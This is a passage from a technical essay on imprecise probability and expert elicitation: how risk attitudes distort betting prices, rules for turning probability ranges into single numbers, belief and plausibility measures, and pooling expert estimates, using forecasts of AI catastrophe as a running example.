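A person with a probability-utility pair will buy *f* up to the price μ at which *f* − μ has zero expected utility, and will sell it down to the price μ at which μ − *f* has zero expected utility. The two prices agree for every gamble if *u* is odd, meaning that losing any amount lowers utility by the same amount that winning it raises utility. If the states include the toss of a fair coin, the prices agree for every gamble only if *u* is odd. Someone who minds losing *x* more than they enjoy winning *x* would refuse both sides of an even bet of *x* on the coin, so their buying price for the bet is below 0 and their selling price is above 0.

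The simplest odd functions are powers that keep the sign of the payoff: a gain of *x* has utility *x*^*a* and a loss of *x* has utility −*x*^*a*. Suppose a person with this utility gives a catastrophe probability *p* and buys a contract that pays 1 if it happens. At price μ they gain 1 − μ with probability *p* and lose μ otherwise, so they break even when

*p*(1 − μ)^*a* = (1 − *p*)μ^*a*.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

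log(μ / (1 − μ)) = (1/*a*) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The log-odds of the price are the log-odds of the probability divided by *a*. A belief of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If *a* is 2, the price has the square root of those odds, 1 to 3, so the person prices the contract at 25%. If *a* is 1/2, the odds are squared to 1 to 81, and the price is about 1.2%.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier states: a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity (C), a smaller disaster (S) and neither (N).

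| Contract pays 1 if | Probability | Price if *a* = 2 | Price if *a* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.012 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.059 |
| N | 0.70 | 0.604 | 0.845 |
| C or S | 0.30 | 0.396 | 0.155 |

The prices of N and "C or S" add up to 1 in both columns, as precise prices for an event and its opposite always do. The utility function's effect shows only in the finer division, where the prices of C, S and N add up to 1.19 in one column and 0.92 in the other. Rescaling these three prices to add up to 1 does not recover the beliefs, because 0.250 would become 0.21 rather than 0.10.

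Varying the stakes would not help here, because power functions preserve scaling, so this person prices a thousand contracts at a thousand times the price of one. With only two states, their prices are a linear expectation under the wrong probability. A price of 25% fits any belief below 50%, given a suitable exponent. For any odd utility function, the price of a single one-unit contract shows only whether the person thinks the event is more or less likely than not.

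With three states, an interviewer who knows that the utility is a power function can do better. Suppose someone prices a contract on each state at 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Equal prices mean equal probabilities, so each state has a probability of 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. The price has odds of 1 to 4, and raising 1/4 to the power 1/2 gives 1/2, so the exponent is 1/2.

These exponents are extreme. With a milder exponent of 0.9, a belief of 10% gives a price of 8.0%, a difference that is probably within the noise of any survey. The proportional difference is larger for smaller risks: a belief of 1% gives a price of 0.6%.

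Other odd utility functions make the price depend on the stakes as well. If a gain of *x* has utility log(1 + *x*) and a loss of *x* has utility −log(1 + *x*), a person who believes 10% prices a payout of 1 at 0.075 and a payout of 1,000 at only 1.15. As before, having exact prices means they must also take the other side of the bet, so they would sell the larger contract for 1.16.

A pair can even reproduce the Allais preferences as a ranking of prices while using the true odds, which the formula in the previous section ignored. The price of the second gamble must fall below the certain million, which requires a 1% chance of losing 1 to outweigh a 10% chance of gaining 0.9. So *u*(1) must be more than ten times *u*(0.9). A power function satisfies this only if its exponent is about 22 or more, which is far too large to describe real people.

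Precise nonlinear prices always leave the credal set empty, but the person who sets them can still have a probability. In the earlier example, a person prices each of three equally likely states at 0.2. The credal set excludes their own probability because a gamble that loses 1 in one state has a price of −0.2, which is higher than its expected monetary payoff of −1/3. But this person maximises expected utility rather than expected money.

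### A price gap without ignorance

Most people are risk-averse: each further unit of money is worth less to them than the one before. Take the utility function *u*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*) and an exact belief of 10%. The person's prices for a contract that pays 1 in a catastrophe are

- buying price = −ln(0.9 + 0.1*e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.065;
- selling price = ln(0.9 + 0.1*e*) ≈ 0.159.

An observer who assumes linear utility would conclude that this person's probability for catastrophe ranges from 6.5% to 15.9%. In fact the person has no doubt about it at all, and the whole gap comes from their dislike of risk. (This function never reaches 1, so Miranda and Zaffalon's way of combining gambles can break down. Two gains of 2 have a total utility of 1.73, which no payoff has. The gambles with positive expected utility still form a coherent set if dominance is the only rule, so the prices are well defined.)

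A strictly risk-averse person's buying price for any real gamble is below its expectation and their selling price is above it. The true probability therefore lies somewhere in the gap, and smaller stakes narrow the gap around it:

| Payout in a catastrophe | Buying price per unit | Selling price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0996 | 0.1005 |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.770 |

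For a person with linear utility and a credal set, the gap per unit is the same at every stake. So if the gap per unit persists as the stakes shrink, smooth risk aversion cannot fully explain it.

People do hesitate over small bets, but an online essay, *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, calls expected utility "a completely ridiculous model" of that hesitation. Suppose someone with exponential utility turns down an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. At any scale that fits this refusal, they must also turn down an even chance of losing 770, however much they could win. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so when a forecaster's prices for a one-euro contract are far apart, ignorance, suspicion of the other party or a special aversion to losses is a more likely cause.

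A more direct method is to compare the contract with one on a known chance. Suppose a person is indifferent between a contract that pays if catastrophe occurs and one that pays the same amount if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. Then their probability of catastrophe is 10%, whatever the shape of their utility function.

Both methods assume that money is worth the same in every state. *Desirability foundations of robust rational decision making* identifies this condition, state independence, with being able to have separate models for beliefs and values. It is doubtful for AI catastrophes. If a euro is worth half as much after one, a person who believes 10% will price a small contract at

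(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%,

and will be indifferent between it and an urn with about five red balls rather than ten. If a euro is worth twice as much, because survivors are desperate for supplies, the price is 18%. No choice of stakes removes this error.

### Wheeler's discounted gambles

In *Discounting Desirable Gambles*, Wheeler (2021) argues that the case for linear utility is weak. Wheeler remarks that wanting your tenth pint as much as your first is "a sign of addiction, not rationality". Defenders of linear utility either restrict it to small stakes or assume it from the start by paying out rewards in lottery tickets.

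His replacement has one adjustable parameter, the discount rate α, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

*u*(*x*, α) = (*x*^(1 − α) − α) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this is *x*. As α approaches 1 it approaches ln *x* + 1, and the constant 1 does not affect any comparison between gambles. The formula requires *x* to be positive, so *x* stands for a person's total wealth after the bet rather than the gain or loss alone. Unlike linear utility, discounted utility does not let us ignore how rich the person is.

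Wheeler's more conservative proposal, additive discounting, keeps the linear theory intact. It converts the gambles a person accepts to a linear scale, applies the theory's usual rules there and converts the results back, much as a probability-utility pair does. He acknowledges that α then has no clear operational meaning, but thinks a range of values may be easier to justify than a single one.

A person who cannot decide on α has a range of buying prices even if their probability is exact. Suppose they own 1 unit, assign catastrophe a probability of exactly 10%, and consider a contract that pays 1 unit if it happens. They would pay up to 0.10 with no discounting, 0.084 if α is 0.5, and 0.070 as α approaches 1. More evidence about AI would not settle which price in this range is right.

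### Does one functional always exist?

*Function-coherent gambles* replaces the particular formula with any continuous, strictly increasing utility function, provided its values can be combined as the third axiom requires. A set D of acceptable gambles must satisfy three axioms:

- F1: D contains no partial losses.
- F2: if *g* is in D and *f* pays at least as much in every state, *f* is in D.
- F3: if *f* and *g* are in D, so is *u*⁻¹(λ*u*(*f*) + μ*u*(*g*)) for all non-negative numbers λ and μ for which this is defined.

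F3 applies the linear theory's additivity and scaling to utilities. The utilities of the acceptable gambles therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members.

The paper's main theorem states that, if this cone is closed and has an interior, there is a linear functional ℓ, unique up to a positive multiple, such that a gamble *f* is acceptable exactly when ℓ(*u*(*f*)) ≥ 0. For two states and logarithmic utility, the functional might be

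0.1 × log(1 + *f*₁) + 0.9 × log(1 + *f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the payoff in a catastrophe and *f*₂ the payoff otherwise. The weights are the person's beliefs and the logarithm is their attitude to money. If the theorem were true, every function-coherent person would have an exact probability.

The claim is not true as stated. A counterexample uses linear utility, which the axioms allow, and the earlier forecaster, who would buy a contract on catastrophe for up to 0.05 and sell it for 0.20 or more. The gambles this forecaster accepts, including those on the boundary, satisfy F1 to F3 and form a closed wedge with an interior. If the forecaster is offered ten contracts at 0.10 each, buying gives them (9, −1) and selling gives them (−9, 1). They refuse both because 0.10 lies between their two prices. But any linear functional assigns these two gambles values that are negatives of each other, so at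 least one value is zero or positive, and a single functional would make that bet acceptable.

The companion paper's proof shows where the argument goes wrong. In it, Wheeler applies the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about separating convex sets, and concludes that the cone equals the set of points where one functional is non-negative. The theorem provides a functional that is non-negative on the whole cone, but that functional may also be non-negative at many points outside it. The two sets are equal only when the cone is a half-space, as in the two-state picture of exact prices, where the cone was a half-plane.

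Under the same technical conditions, the axioms do imply that a gamble *f* is acceptable exactly when ℓ(*u*(*f*)) ≥ 0 for every ℓ in some set of functionals. With finitely many states, each functional can be rescaled into a probability, so this is a credal set combined with a utility function. Getting a single probability requires a further axiom, such as that for every list of utilities, one per state, the cone contains either the list or its negative. That axiom rules out indecision, so the exact probability comes from assuming completeness rather than from function-coherence.

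The repair arguably makes the theory more useful, because it can describe a forecaster who has both a range of probabilities and an aversion to risk. Both contribute to the gap between the forecaster's buying and selling prices. At very small stakes, if money is worth the same in every state, these prices per unit approach the ends of the probability range.

### When returns multiply

Wheeler's other, more radical proposal in 2021 already used the coin toss described earlier, which raises a person's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. After 30 rounds, average wealth is 4.3 times the starting amount, but the median is 0.21 times, and the chance of being ahead is about 29%. A few very large winners account for the high average. Running many bets side by side would bring a person's result closer to the average, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Wheeler suggests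 choosing α to reflect how many bets a person can run in parallel.

The companion paper builds this into the rule for combining gambles. If *f* and *g* are proportional changes in wealth,

*f* ⊕ *g* = (1 + *f*)(1 + *g*) − 1.

Returns of 10% and 20% combine into 32%, not 30%, because returns compound. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this is the probability-utility recipe again with *u*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*). But here the reason for the logarithm is the way the gamble repeats. The physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, whom Wheeler follows, hold that this is a fact about the gamble and not about anyone's taste for risk.

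The formula combines payoffs in the same state. If the only states are heads and tails, combining the coin bet with itself gives +125% or −64% and leaves out the case of one head and one tail. Representing two separate tosses requires a state for each pair of results.

The rule gives a person good reason to care about stakes even if they are certain that the coin is fair and their probability of heads is exactly one half at every stake. At full size, a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so they should refuse repeated play. At half size the factor is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so they break even. At a quarter it is 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so they should accept.

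The rule requires every payoff to be greater than −1, which excludes any gamble in which a person could lose everything. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of leaving someone with a billionth of their wealth. Under the logarithmic standard, they should accept only if the other outcome multiplies their wealth by at least ten. The required factor grows without limit as the remaining fraction shrinks, and if nothing would remain, no prize is large enough. A forecaster who treats extinction as the loss of everything would refuse the risk whether they thought its probability was 10% or one in a billion, so we can't tell from their refusal which of the two they believe.

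## Reducing a range of probabilities to one number

A forecaster who has only a range of probabilities may still have to answer a survey that accepts one number. The earlier forecaster had exact probabilities for AI systems far beyond human ability and for a failure to control them, but no view on how the two claims are connected. The probability that both are true could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Suppose that a catastrophe happens exactly when both claims are true, and that the forecaster has no idea whether it would be extinction or permanent disempowerment. What single number should they give for each outcome, and for "either"?

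Three common rules give three sets of answers.

| Rule | Extinction | Disempowerment | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 15% | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Pignistic | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Maximum entropy | 15% | 15% | 30% | 70% |

The pignistic and maximum-entropy figures are probabilities because those for extinction, disempowerment and "neither" add up to 100%, and the figure for "either" is the sum of the first two. The midpoint rule's figures for the same three outcomes add up to 115%, so they are not probabilities.

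### How each rule works

The midpoint rule averages the lowest and highest probabilities the forecaster leaves open. Extinction could receive all of the 0.3 or none of it, so its range is 0 to 0.3 and its midpoint is 0.15. Disempowerment has the same range, and so does "either", because the two outcomes share a single 0.3.

The pignistic rule comes from the Brussels researcher Philippe Smets, who named it after *pignus*, Latin for a bet. Smets distinguished a "credal" level, at which a person holds beliefs that may be vague, from a "pignistic" level, at which they turn those beliefs into one probability to act. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets 2013), written around 1990, derives the conversion from a few requirements. The most important is that if a random device decides which of two situations a person faces, their betting probabilities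 should be the average of those they would use in each situation, weighted by the device's probabilities. The rule must also treat outcomes alike when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them, and leave beliefs unchanged if they already form a probability.

To apply this, suppose the forecaster's evidence is a coded message that means "no catastrophe" with probability 0.7 and nothing at all with probability 0.3. This reproduces the forecaster's ranges, because the 0.3 could be divided among the three outcomes in any proportion. "Neither" gets a probability of 1 if the message means "no catastrophe", and each outcome gets 1/3 if it means nothing. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives extinction and disempowerment 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 each, and "neither" 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80.

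Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, a review of the field, states the general rule. Evidence gives each set of outcomes A a mass *m*(A), which is the probability that the evidence points to A and to nothing narrower. The pignistic rule divides every mass equally among the members of its set:

probability of outcome *c* = the sum of *m*(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain *c*,

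where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. As *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) points out, this is the same formula as the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint profit among partners. Add the three outcomes one at a time in random order, and credit each with whatever it adds to the upper probability of the set so far. Extinction adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 0.1.

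Maximum entropy picks the most spread-out distribution in the credal set, on the grounds that it adds the least information to what the forecaster has said. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the outcomes. Let *t* be the total probability of catastrophe. For any *t*, entropy is greatest when extinction and disempowerment each get *t*/2. With that split, entropy rises with *t* until all three outcomes are equally likely, at *t* = 2/3. The forecaster's upper limit is 0.3, so the rule sets *t* to 0.3 and assigns 0.15 to extinction, 0.15 to disempowerment and 0.7 to no catastrophe. It would assign the same three probabilities if the forecaster were certain that the total was exactly 0.3, or gave a range from 0.2 to 0.3.

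*Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty* (2012) names the Shapley value and maximum entropy as natural ways to choose one distribution from a set. But the Shapley value gives a 20% risk of catastrophe and maximum entropy gives 30%, and no fact about AI explains the difference.

### The midpoint as a system of prices

Although the midpoint figures are not a probability, they are a consistent set of exact prices in the nonlinear theory. Let L(*f*) and U(*f*) be the forecaster's lower and upper previsions for a gamble *f*, the lowest and highest expectations under their credal set, and let

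M(*f*) = ½L(*f*) + ½U(*f*).

M has three properties:

- It is monotone. If *f* pays at least as much as *g* in every state, then L(*f*) ≥ L(*g*) and U(*f*) ≥ U(*g*), so M(*f*) ≥ M(*g*).
- It shifts with constants. Adding a sure amount *c* to *f* raises both L(*f*) and U(*f*) by *c*, so M(*f* + *c*) = M(*f*) + *c*.
- It changes sign with the gamble. Since L(−*f*) = −U(*f*) and U(−*f*) = −L(*f*), M(−*f*) = −½U(*f*) − ½L(*f*) = −M(*f*).

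Miranda and Zaffalon's results imply that, when dominance is the only rule of inference, a function is a precise prevision if and only if it has these properties. M also scales with the stakes, because L and U do. Additivity is the only property of a linear expectation that M can lack, and M lacks it here. Contracts on extinction and disempowerment are worth 0.15 each, but the pair is worth 0.15 rather than 0.30, which a trader could exploit.

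Under the definition in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, prices that change sign when the gamble does are linear only if they are also coherent as buying prices in the standard theory. The midpoint prices in this example are not coherent, because they value a pair of gambles at less than the sum of its parts, which a coherent buyer never does.

The failure matters when someone calculates with the published figures. Suppose again that extinction counts as a loss of 100 and disempowerment as a loss of 20. The expected loss ranges from 0, if there is no chance of catastrophe, to 30, if extinction has the whole 0.3 probability. The midpoint of that range is 15. But a reader who multiplies these losses by the published midpoints, 15% for extinction and 15% for disempowerment, will get 15 + 3 = 18. Anyone who uses midpoints should therefore calculate the range of the final quantity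 before taking a midpoint.

The midpoint between the lower and upper previsions is sometimes a linear expectation. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, describes two tosses of a coin, each fair on its own, where the second may depend on the first in any way. To find the lower prevision of a gamble, add its payoffs on the two results where the tosses match, add its payoffs on the two where they differ, and take half of the smaller sum. The upper prevision is half of the larger sum. Their average is a quarter of all four payoffs added together, which is the expectation for two independent fair tosses. The midpoint rule therefore replaces ignorance about how the tosses are related with an assumption of independence, and someone who saw only the resulting numbers could not tell that it had done so.

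The midpoint is linear exactly when the credal set has a centre of symmetry. Walley's coin has one, and so does every range for a single event and its opposite. The forecaster's credal set has none, because it is a triangle whose corners are no risk, 0.3 on extinction and 0.3 on disempowerment. The midpoints of separate outcomes can also add up to less than 100%. In a football example of Walley's, a win has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3, so the midpoints add up to 23/24.

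### Other weights

The midpoint is one case of a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, which weights the two ends of the range by a pessimism index α between 0 and 1:

H(*f*) = αL(*f*) + (1 − α)U(*f*).

Denœux reports one interpretation in which α is the person's probability that the uncertainty will turn out badly for them. In Jaffray's version of the theory, we can measure α by asking a person which lottery between the worst and best outcomes they find just as good as an unknown outcome between the two.

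Any α gives a rule that is monotone and shifts with constants. The sign condition is what singles out one half. Suppose a person accepts a gamble whenever its H-value is positive. They will buy *f* for up to αL(*f*) + (1 − α)U(*f*). Selling *f* means taking on −*f*, whose worst case is the best case of *f*, so the weights swap and their selling price is αU(*f*) + (1 − α)L(*f*). The gap is

selling price − buying price = (2α − 1)(U(*f*) − L(*f*)).

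If α is 0.7, the forecaster buys a contract on "either" for up to 0.09 and sells it for 0.21 or more. The width of the range has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.12, but the two prices are equal only when α is ½. If α is below ½, the buying price exceeds the selling price, so the forecaster would buy a contract for more than they would accept for it a moment later.

A rule for choosing α can unintentionally make a forecaster willing to buy a contract for more than they would sell it for. Denœux describes a proposal by Ma and colleagues to set α equal to a measure of how ambiguous the evidence is, so that people become more cautious as they know less. For a contract on "either", this measure is 0.3. A forecaster who used it for both purchases and sales would buy the contract for up to 0.21 and sell it for anything above 0.09. Denœux considers the proposal weakly justified, and these prices are a further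 reason to doubt it.

Readers cannot infer α from a single published number. A pessimistic buyer's "9%" and an optimistic buyer's "21%" could both come from a range of 0 to 30%.

### How finely to list the outcomes

The pignistic rule has no pessimism index, but its result depends on how the forecaster lists the possible outcomes. If the list contains only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the rule splits the uninformative message's 0.3 equally between them, and the risk is 15%. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and disempowerment raises it to 20%. With *k* kinds of catastrophe and *j* kinds of ordinary future on the list, the pignistic figure for catastrophe is 0.3 × *k*/(*k* + *j*).

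| Kinds of catastrophe | Kinds of ordinary future | Pignistic | Maximum entropy | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 9 | 1 | 27% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 8 | 6% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 18 | 3% | 10% | 15% |

Two forecasters with the same evidence could therefore report 27% and 3% because one has thought harder about how things might go wrong and the other about how they might go right. Denœux cites a general result by Wilson that refining the list of outcomes can move the pignistic expectation of a gamble across the whole range between its lower and upper previsions. Smets answered that a person must choose a "betting frame", a fixed list of outcomes, before calculating. Denœux replies that it is often unclear how to choose one. Unlike a die with its six faces, the future of AI has no obvious list of outcomes.

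Maximum entropy has the same weakness. With 18 kinds of ordinary future, the most spread-out distribution gives each of the 20 outcomes 5%, so the two catastrophes together get 10%. *Measure Selection* (2013) describes the problem as a failure of representation independence, in which the answer depends on inessential choices of language as well as on what the person knows.

The pignistic rule gives equal weight to the outcomes within each set that the evidence does not distinguish. Denœux shows that equal weighting can make a choice depend on an irrelevant distinction. In his example, an investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur and weights them equally. The first stock has an average payoff of 41 and the second 40.3, so the investor prefers the first. If the first scenario is split in two according to whether there is life on Mars, the payoffs do not change,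 but weighting the four scenarios equally gives averages of 36.25 and 42.5, so the investor switches to the second stock.

No rule can always return a probability and treat outcomes equally when the evidence favors none of them, without depending on how the outcomes are listed. If a forecaster with no evidence uses the list "catastrophe, no catastrophe", equal treatment gives each a probability of one half. If the list is "extinction, disempowerment, neither", each gets one third, so the probability of catastrophe rises to two thirds. The midpoint rule gives catastrophe one half on either list, but it also gives one half to extinction and one half to disempowerment. It avoids depending on the list only because its figures for extinction and disempowerment need not add up to its figure for catastrophe.

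Jaffray's axioms, which Denœux also reviews, turn this into an argument for Hurwicz's rule over the pignistic one. Suppose we know only that one policy ends in extinction, disempowerment or neither, with losses of 100, 20 and 0, and that another ends in extinction or neither. The pignistic rule gives expected losses of 40 and 50. Jaffray holds that the two policies are equally good because they have the same worst and best outcomes. There could be three hidden states in which the first policy has losses of 0, 20 and 100 and the second has losses of 0, 100 and 100, so the first is never worse. But the second could instead have losses of 0, 0 and 100 in those states, and then it is never worse. Since we know nothing about the hidden states, each policy must be at least as good as the other.

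This argument treats a policy as only its set of possible outcomes. Someone might reasonably object that a policy with a milder way to fail is better, but they couldn't say how much better without some view of how likely the milder failure is, and they have none. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory* instead criticizes the pignistic rule for leaving no room for a person's attitude to ambiguity, since everyone with the same evidence and the same list must state the same number.

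### Belief and plausibility

In a brief published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in May 2026, Lohn argues that a single probability is not enough to describe AI risk, and promotes two further numbers from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions. The *belief* in a claim is the mass of the evidence that implies it. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, which is the mass of everything that does not rule it out. In the running example, catastrophe has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3.

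Lohn illustrates the difference between belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two faces are blank, so at most four can have a star, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 2/3. The gap of 1/2 is the share of faces you have not seen. If you saw them all, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

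For the probability of a star, Lohn suggests 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces you have seen. The midpoint and pignistic rules both give 5/12, because they count each unseen face as half a star. Maximum entropy gives 1/2.

Lohn writes a forecaster's state of mind as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The brief converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

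*p* = C / (C + N),

which simply leaves the ignorance out. *The intersection probability* (2022) lists a rule of this kind, the relative belief of single outcomes, among several ways to turn a belief function into a probability. It works well for the die if the unseen faces resemble the others. It works badly in the running example, where the triplet is [0, 0.7, 0.3] and the formula gives a probability of 0 to a catastrophe with a plausibility of 30%. If a forecaster has no evidence either way, the formula gives 0/0 and so no answer.

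A similar rule uses plausibilities instead, and divides each by their sum. The plausibilities of extinction, disempowerment and neither are 0.3, 0.3 and 1. The rule therefore gives 18.75% to each catastrophe, or 37.5% in total, although the forecaster was sure that the total was at most 30%. Denœux notes that this rule is compatible with Dempster's method of combining evidence, but knows of no argument for basing decisions on it.

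The brief's formula shows how much information is lost when a belief is reduced to a single number. Lohn takes a study in which a group worried about AI put extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The worried group's 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which makes extinction fairly likely and leaves nothing unknown. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where there is hardly any evidence for or against extinction. The plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. The two groups could even have the same belief in extinction. [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25% and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%, so the groups might disagree only about how strong the case *against* extinction is. Lohn doesn't think this happened, since the worried group found precedents for extinction persuasive and probably had a higher C, but the published probabilities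 alone are not enough to rule it out.

Belief and plausibility are not always the ends of a range of probabilities. Lohn warns that they can stop being bounds once an analyst combines conflicting evidence. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (Smets, 2013) gives another case, in which a random process picks A, B or C. We know that either A and B have a chance of one half each, or A and C do. A therefore has a chance of exactly one half, yet Smets's method gives it a belief of 1/3 and a plausibility of 2/3. If the possible outcomes were listed as just "A" and "not A", the method would return exactly one half. So even the range can depend on how the outcomes are listed, at least in this version of the theory.

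### Two numbers or one?

Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts how probable an AI catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers to these two added questions give C and N, and whatever remains is ignorance.

The case for asking depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as which face of a die comes up, from ignorance, such as what is on the faces. Probability handles randomness well, but most of the uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance. A government has a reason to pay for research if it learns that experts are ignorant, and a reason to act on the danger now if it learns that they are well informed and see a one-in-four chance. The words are also already familiar, and even Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of belief functions, grants that they suit the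 way people summarise evidence.

The two numbers can also mislead. Lohn expects high ignorance to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". But someone who knows almost nothing must give a plausibility near 1 to both catastrophe and its absence, and to any other unstudied danger. A government therefore cannot use high plausibility alone to decide which danger to spend money on.

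Quantifying ignorance does not remove it either. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities, with which they have had more practice. Suppose an expert says 20% and an analyst considers that expert 30% reliable. The brief multiplies the expert's certainties by 0.3, which turns the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The formula C/(C + N) still gives 20%, and would do so even if the expert were only 1% reliable. The pignistic rule gives 41%, and its answer moves towards 50% as reliability falls. Neither rule is clearly right, and the analyst had to make up the 30% reliability figure.

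Smets had a more basic reason for wanting one number: anyone who has to act must bet at some odds, and odds that do not form a probability expose them to a sure loss. This justifies computing a probability when a decision is due, but not discarding the range beforehand. Smets kept the range and the probability separate because new information changes them differently. Suppose the forecaster in the running example learns that disempowerment is impossible. Someone who kept only the pignistic figures, 10% for extinction and 80% for neither, would rescale them and put extinction at 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Smets would return to the original evidence, split the 0.3 evenly between the two remaining outcomes, and put extinction at 15%. A reader who had seen only the published 10% could not make this correction.

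## Combining several estimates into one

Suppose three experts give exact probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% for the same catastrophe. Anyone who wants one number from them has to choose a rule. The mean is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third rule averages the log-odds. It turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), averages their logarithms and converts the result back. The odds here are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, which combine to about 1 to 9.6, or a probability of 9.4%. Another option is to choose no rule and report the whole range, 1% to 50%.

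The rules react very differently when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% | 1% to 50% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% | 0.01% to 50% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 36.7% | 10% | 32.5% | 1% to 99% |

If the most optimistic expert's estimate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the mean hardly changes, but the log-odds average falls by three quarters. If any expert says exactly 0, the log-odds average is 0 whatever the others say, unless one of them says 100%, in which case it is undefined. The worried group and the sceptics mentioned earlier put extinction at 25% and 0.1%. The mean of those two estimates is 12.6%, and their log-odds average is 1.8%.

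### Which rule fits which situation

An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The log-odds average is 3.2%, but the essay favours the mean, 5.5%. The mean is clearly right if the listener thinks one of the figures is correct but has no idea which. Suppose one inspector says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion. The log-odds average is about one in 32,000, low enough that someone might drive across, while the mean is 25%.

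The mean does badly when each expert knows something that the others don't. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. Any average of the two would make the first doctor less confident, although the colleague's agreement seems like a reason for more confidence. If both doctors started from even odds and had entirely separate evidence, we should multiply their odds, 97/3 and 96/4, which gives 776 to 1, or 99.9%. If they had the same evidence, the colleague's opinion would add no new evidence, and some kind of average would be reasonable.

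Averaging log-odds has been slightly more accurate than taking the median or mean in forecasting records, though no resolved question is about human extinction. On 856 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a weighted average of log-odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. On a more recent set of 330 questions, the scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094, respectively.

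### Extremising

Experts who each have only part of the evidence usually give probabilities closer to 50% than someone with all of it would. Extremising corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. When two experts start from even odds and have separate evidence, the right factor is 2, as in the case of the doctors.

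In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that extremising factors between about 1.16 and 3.92 worked best on forecasts of geopolitical events. In later tests on Metaculus questions, extremising made the log-odds average slightly less accurate, and some of its success in the original tournament may have been luck. However, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden gave a theoretical argument for extremising in 2021. They showed that, if each further expert's information adds less than the one before, pushing the average away from the experts' shared starting point gives a better worst-case guarantee than the average alone. For a large group the best factor is about 1.73. In 2023 they showed how to learn good weights for the experts from a long series of past questions, provided the experts' probabilities match how often events happen.

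Neither result helps much with an AI catastrophe. There is no series of past catastrophes to learn from, and people who study AI risk have no agreed starting point, so an extremised estimate mostly reflects which one is chosen. With a factor of 1.73, our three experts' 9.4% becomes 2.0% if they started from 50%, but 36% if they started from 1% and their evidence raised their estimates. Even with a starting point of 50%, Satopää's range of factors gives anything from 6.7% down to 0.014%.

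### Do the pooled numbers add up?

Now suppose that two experts agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe but divide it differently between extinction and permanent disempowerment.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Expert B | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Mean | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Log-odds, one event at a time | 4.0% | 4.0% | 10% |
| Log-odds, all three outcomes together | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
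| Whole range | 2% to 8% | 2% to 8% | 10% |

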